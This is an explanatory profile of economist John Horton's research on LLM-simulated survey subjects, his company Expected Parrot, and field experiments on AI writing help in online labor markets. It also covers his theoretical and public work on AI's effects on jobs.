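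George Gui and Olivier Toubia pointed out in 2023 that changing one detail of a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In the hiring simulation, if the prompt doesn't give the typical wage, the model may infer it from the wages applicants ask for, which the minimum wage changes. Horton and colleagues answer, correctly, that human subjects fill in missing details too. But the shift towards experienced workers more than tripled when they added one sentence about the typical wage, so the size of a simulated effect can't be assumed to be accurate.

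People who write on the internet are also not a representative sample. Horton replies, much as he did when defending Mechanical Turk, that economists mostly study tendencies they expect nearly everyone to share, such as buying less when the price goes up. He and his co-authors also compare an LLM to a random number generator that reproduces the variety in its training data, and reject the idea that it gives a sort of average opinion.

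Their own results are evidence against that comparison. GPT-4o nearly always asked for 19 shekels, and in the snow shovel survey about half the combinations of politics and price produced the same answer 100 times out of 100. Real people vary much more. One use that Horton recommends, and that Stanford University (2025) also describes, is working out how many people a study needs. Simulated subjects who agree too much will make the required sample look too small.

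Nobody fully understands why an LLM gives the answers it does. Horton and colleagues say that economists can study choices without studying neurons, but they accept that if a prompt based on a theory improves predictions, that doesn't prove the theory is true of people. They discuss a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi rides. It predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its answers had missing and invented streets, and it did much worse when there were detours. Horton and colleagues' solution is to give simulated subjects explicit rules, such as "you only care about fairness", because a description like "a 30-year-old man" relies on the model's unreliable picture of what such a man would do.

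Outside researchers are still working out when simulated subjects can be trusted. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues retrained an LLM to predict behavior in psychology experiments. Horton and colleagues cite this as a success in an area that the internet covers well. Hullman, Broska and colleagues are more cautious, writing in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that there is limited guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behavior.

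Horton agrees with more cautious researchers that findings about people still need data from people. His last simulation concerned a finding by the economist Ryan Oprea that people show a well-known pattern of attitudes to risk even in choices that involve no risk. Oprea argued that the pattern comes from complexity, but critics replied that his subjects had misunderstood the instructions. In the simulation, the more capable models showed the pattern most clearly when told that they were "very bad at math", which fits Oprea's explanation. But Horton and his colleagues say that only human data can settle the dispute.

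Researchers can also combine simulated and human subjects. In a method called prediction-powered inference, they ask a modest number of people and their simulated counterparts the same questions, measure how far apart the answers are, and use the difference to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. The more accurate the simulation, the fewer people they need, and the correction keeps even a poor simulation from biasing the result.

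### Expected Parrot and Anthropic

Horton has turned the method into a business, Expected Parrot. He founded it with Robin Horton, its chief executive, who previously worked on legal data at Uber. Its main product for researchers is EDSL, a free, open-source Python package that sends the same survey to different LLMs and stores the answers so that others can check them. Horton says in *Expected Parrot* he wants to build the tools that automated social science needs.

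Expected Parrot also has a web app for businesses to test prices, products or messages on simulated customers. Users can send the same survey to human respondents to check the simulated answers. According to a profile by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, Expected Parrot works with firms including Upwork, the former oDesk.

Horton's advice to businesses is much like his advice to economists. Stackpole reports in *Generative AI as a tool for market research* that Horton sees simulation as a rehearsal for expensive research. A company might test three or four versions of a product on real customers, he said, but not 700,000. He recommends trying several models and wordings, and keeping records that others can audit.

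He therefore has a financial interest in whether people accept simulated subjects. The 2026 versions of the *Homo silicus* paper and *General Social Agents* disclose that all their authors have a stake in Expected Parrot, and that Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, a role he has held since 2025. Anthropic makes the Claude models used in some of the simulations, but the papers aren't meant to show that Claude is better than its rivals, so his stake in Expected Parrot is the more serious conflict.

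The test on 1,500 games has the best protection against researchers adjusting the prompts to get a better result, because Manning and Horton registered their design, analysis and all the simulated answers before collecting the human choices. The only comparison they added later was with one of the two standard theories, after readers suggested it.

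## What does he find, and say, about AI's effect on work?

Horton's evidence on how AI affects work again comes from online labor markets, and much of it is from joint work with Emma Wiles, who earlier published as Emma van Inwegen. Wiles finished her PhD at MIT Sloan in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at Boston University. In two large experiments, she and Horton tested software that helps people write the documents they use to find work or workers. Jobseekers who got help found work more often, while employers who got help posted more jobs but made no more hires.

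### Help with résumés

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the first experiment, which took place in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The researchers randomly divided 480,948 people who were signing up to look for work on a large platform, and gave half of them a writing tool for the profile that serves as their résumé. The tool underlined mistakes and clumsy phrases and suggested corrections, such as "tiny rooms" for "rooms that are tiny", but it could not write anything itself.

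Many people never finished signing up, so the main results cover the 194,700 whose profiles the platform approved and who had written something in them. The tool had no effect on who got that far. It raised the chance of getting hired in the first month by 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 13% in the paper's first version (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). Among workers who found jobs, those in the treatment group earned 10% more an hour than those in the control group. The treatment group hadn't bid for higher wages, and Wiles and her co-authors think the tool changed which people got hired, not what a given person earned.

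The researchers wanted to know why employers care about writing. A clean résumé may signal ability or care, in which case the tool helps careless people look careful, and employers should end up disappointed. Or good writing may just make it easier to see what someone can do, which they call the "clarity view".

They favor clarity, because employers seemed equally satisfied with both groups. In the private ratings employers give when a contract ends, workers who had the tool averaged 8.84 out of ten and the rest averaged 8.835. Employers were also about as likely to rehire workers from either group. This is good evidence that the tool did not mislead employers in general, but much weaker evidence about the workers who got jobs because of it, who were only about one in 14 of the treated workers hired. The confidence interval for the treated group's average ran from 8.74 to 8.94, so those extra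 workers could have scored a full point lower without moving the average out of that range. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they had an 80% chance of detecting an even smaller drop, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The experiment also can't show whether the extra hires displaced other jobseekers. Wiles and her co-authors expected little displacement, and Horton detected none in his earlier experiment with recommendations. But part of the benefit may have been an advantage over people with worse résumés, and that part would disappear if everyone had the tool.

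The 2021 tool corrected what people had written, whereas an LLM can write a whole application for someone who has barely read the job description, so the result is not evidence about ChatGPT. The abstract of the article, published in *Management Science* in 2025, recommends only nongenerative assistance to platforms. Galdin and Silbert (2025) study how LLMs weaken written applications as a signal to employers.

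### AI-written job posts

The second experiment did use an LLM, and this time employers got the help. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) studied 181,962 employers starting their first job post on a large online labor market in June and July 2023. The platform randomly offered some of them an AI-written first draft. Employers who accepted the offer typed a sentence or two, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo turned into a full post. One employer asked for an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI restated this and added that the ideal candidate should have "attention to detail" and "time management skills".

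About three quarters of the posts in the treated group began with an AI draft, and most employers who used one changed little. These are the results for every 1,000 employers:

| | No AI offered | AI offered |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | about 4,050 | about 5,230 |
| Employers who hired someone | 48 | 48 |

Employers who were offered AI also spent 4.5 minutes on a post instead of 8. Workers sent them almost 1,200 more applications, but the number of these employers who hired anyone was no higher. The share of posts that led to a hire fell from 19% to about 16%. Wiles and Horton did not set out to study pay.

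They give two reasons why more posts did not produce more matches. The first is that AI brought in employers with less to gain from hiring. Only a quarter of first-time employers who start a post normally finish it, and some of those who give up probably don't need anyone very much. Employers in the treated group also interviewed fewer applicants, which fits this explanation.

The second reason is that AI replaced effort. An employer who thinks hard about a job can describe it precisely, and people with the right skills apply. In Wiles and Horton's model, the chance of getting at least one suitable applicant is, in simplified form,

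1 − (1 − q)^N

where *N* is the number of applicants and *q* is the chance that any one of them is suitable. Suppose 16 people apply, which was about the average. If a careful post makes *q* 10%, the employer has an 81% chance of finding someone suitable. If a vague post makes it 5%, the chance is 56%. An AI draft might come in between, at 7%, which gives 69%. It therefore helps an employer who would have written a vague post and hurts one who would have written a careful post but now settles for the draft. The overall effect depends on how many employers there are of each kind.

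The wording of the posts supports this explanation. Posts in the treated group were modestly more alike, by about a tenth of the range between the most unusual and the most typical posts. The applicants were no worse by the platform's own measure, which suggests that the problem was their fit for the jobs rather than their quality.

Nobody can tell which of the treated group's posts would have existed without AI, so the experiment can't fully separate the two reasons. But the total number of hires didn't change. If the additional posts had led to hires even half as often as ordinary ones, there would have been about five more hires per 1,000 employers, a difference the experiment was large enough to detect. So either the employers behind those posts almost never hired, or AI drafts kept some other employers from making hires they otherwise would have made.

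The help did have some value for employers outside the main English-speaking countries. Their posts attracted 1.75 more applications on average, while posts by employers in those countries attracted about the same number as before. But workers accepted these employers' offers 63% of the time instead of 69%.

In a revised version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved. Wiles explained part of the problem in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Before AI, a long, detailed post showed that the employer was serious, because it took time to write. With AI, some of the posts that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

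Wiles suggested charging employers 10 cents or a dollar to use the tool. That might deter people who are only curious about who would apply, but it wouldn't make a generic post more informative. A tool that prompted employers with follow-up questions might do better, and current models are far more capable of this than GPT-3.5 was. The finding about incentives is likely to last. Employers had every reason to use the tool, because the time it wasted was other people's.

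### How Flash programmers adjusted

Horton has also studied what happens to workers when employers stop wanting their skill. Adobe Flash was once a popular set of tools for creating internet applications, but demand for Flash work collapsed after Steve Jobs announced in 2010 that Apple would no longer support it. In *The Death of a Technical Skill* (2020), Horton and Prasanna Tambe, an economist of technology at the Wharton School, studied how this affected Flash programmers in an online labor market.

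Hours of Flash work fell sharply, but hourly wages hardly changed, according to an abstract from ERIM, a management research institute in Rotterdam. A collapse in demand should push wages down, but programmers left so quickly that there were about as many of them per Flash job as before. Younger and less specialized programmers left first, along with those who had another good skill, and newcomers avoided Flash altogether.

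Programmers had a reason to leave Flash even while wages held steady, because a programming job also provides experience that can raise future earnings. Suppose a Flash job pays $30 an hour and a programmer thinks the experience is worth another $5 an hour. Once Flash has no future, that experience loses this value, and the employer would have to pay $35 an hour to make the job equally attractive.

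According to EAAMO's notes on his March 2017 talk, Horton had already suggested that workers accept lower pay to use an up-and-coming technology and charge a "Flash penalty" to use a dying one. Consistent with this, Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that workers avoid projects with declining skills "absent substantial wage premiums". But the typical Flash wage did not rise, so employers who stayed with Flash did not, on average, pay a visible penalty. One explanation may be that the remaining workers tended to be older. Older workers had fewer years in which to use a new skill and minded less about working with an old one.

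The result is encouraging about how fast people can adapt, but workers whose hourly wage holds steady still earn less if they get fewer hours of work. Also, the Flash programmers who switched could do so because employers still wanted other kinds of programming. If a technology reduced demand for many skills at once, workers would have fewer alternatives.

### Why the order of tasks matters

Economists often estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI by counting the tasks that AI could do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which Horton wrote with Mert Demirer, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Peyman Shahidi, suggests that the order of those tasks matters too. MIT Sloan lists three predictions from the paper's model: AI will tend to do several steps in a row, a job will use less AI if the steps AI is good at are scattered, and AI is more likely to do a step if it already does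 the one before or after.

The time it takes to check AI's work is one reason this could happen. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 10 minutes. AI can do the first and third instantly, but a person needs 12 minutes to check the work each time AI hands it back. Using AI for either step alone would add two minutes to the job. Using it for both, with a person doing the middle step, would take 12 + 10 + 12 = 34 minutes, against 30 without AI. If the two AI steps were next to each other, one check would cover both and the job would take 22 minutes.

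Now suppose AI becomes able to do the middle step, but so badly that checking it takes five extra minutes. On its own, that step is still better left to a person, but AI can now do the whole chain with a single 17-minute check. This small improvement cuts the job from 30 minutes to 17. If real jobs work like this, two occupations with the same number of AI-suited tasks could change by very different amounts, and an occupation could go from hardly using AI to using it for nearly everything.

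### Markets with AI agents

Horton's other theory paper, *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), is about trade between people or firms. He and Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning and Andrey Fradkin ask what happens when AI agents, software that acts in a market on someone's behalf, make searching and bargaining easy. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied transaction costs, the time, effort and money a trade takes beyond the price itself. These include finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Coase argued that firms exist partly because of these costs, since it is often easier to tell an employee what to do than to buy every small piece of work from an outsider.

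If agents made these costs very small, a buyer could compare thousands of offers instead of three, and firms might outsource more of the work they now do themselves. Online labor markets could benefit, because an agent could handle much of the work of hiring and managing someone remotely.

The job-post experiment suggests a risk in making communication easier. Writing a post took eight minutes, and that effort kept out employers who weren't serious. An agent could apply for a thousand jobs with almost no effort from the worker, but a person or another agent would then have to sort through the applications. Easy communication is most useful when the people receiving it can tell which messages to take seriously.

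### What he has said about AI and jobs

Horton's public comments on automation go back at least to September 2013, when he described a tour of a global financial company's call center in *Impressions from a visit to a large call center*. He saw little sign that technology would soon make the work much more productive. The big gains had come years earlier from "press 1 for accounts" menus, and nobody was talking about automating answers to customers' questions. The company did want an easy way to verify callers' identities, which would have raised productivity by 20 to 30%.

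That was a fair report of one company's outlook, and it shows how little people inside an industry may see coming. About ten years later, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsay Raymond found that customer service agents resolved more complaints when an LLM suggested replies. Horton cites their study in his fullest statement on AI and jobs, an essay written with Wiles for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. The essay, *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), came out in October 2024, the year before Horton became an adviser to Anthropic.

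They distinguish automation, in which AI replaces workers, from the new tasks and jobs that a technology creates. The new work is harder to see, but they cite an estimate that each year about 0.5% of the US workforce is in occupations that did not exist the year before. They expect employment to recover in the long run, but warn that during the adjustment some people could earn less for the rest of their careers or leave the workforce early.

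Wiles and Horton are more cautious about productivity gains than the laboratory studies they review would suggest. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished about 50% faster, but researchers had chosen the tasks, and AI could sometimes do them with almost no human help. Wiles and Horton write that results in real workplaces are mostly "more negative", but their examples are evenly split: surgeons working with robots and the customer service agents did better, while the employers in their own experiment and recruiters who trusted a good AI too much did worse. AI can do harm even when people are free to ignore it, because they often accept a suggestion when their own work would have been better.

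Several of the studies also found that AI helped the least skilled most. It saved time for the worst taxi drivers but not the best, and it improved weak law students' exam answers while making the strongest students' answers worse. Wiles and Horton think this could narrow pay differences within an occupation. Inequality across the whole economy could still grow if AI raises productivity most in jobs that already pay well, such as law and software.

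They caution that nearly all of this evidence concerns people who start using AI while others around them don't, and that the effects of widespread use are unknown. They are more optimistic about workers who fail to adapt. In their example, younger programmers moved on from Flash, which protected the wages of those who couldn't.

They also ask whether everyone would be out of a job if AI became better than people at everything. They think this is unlikely, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can sequence 100 genomes or do 12 sets of accounts, while a person can sequence one genome or do 10 sets of accounts in an hour. AI is better at both. But having AI do 10 sets of accounts means giving up about 83 genomes, while having a person do them means giving up one, so it makes sense to leave the accounts to people.

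By this argument, people would still have something useful to do, but they might not be able to live on the pay. If an hour of computing costs $6, no employer will pay a person more than $5 for ten sets of accounts. Wiles and Horton rely on computing power being limited, and the wage in this example depends on how limited it is. Strong demand for sequencing could make computing expensive and accountants well paid, while cheap, plentiful computing would push their wages towards zero.
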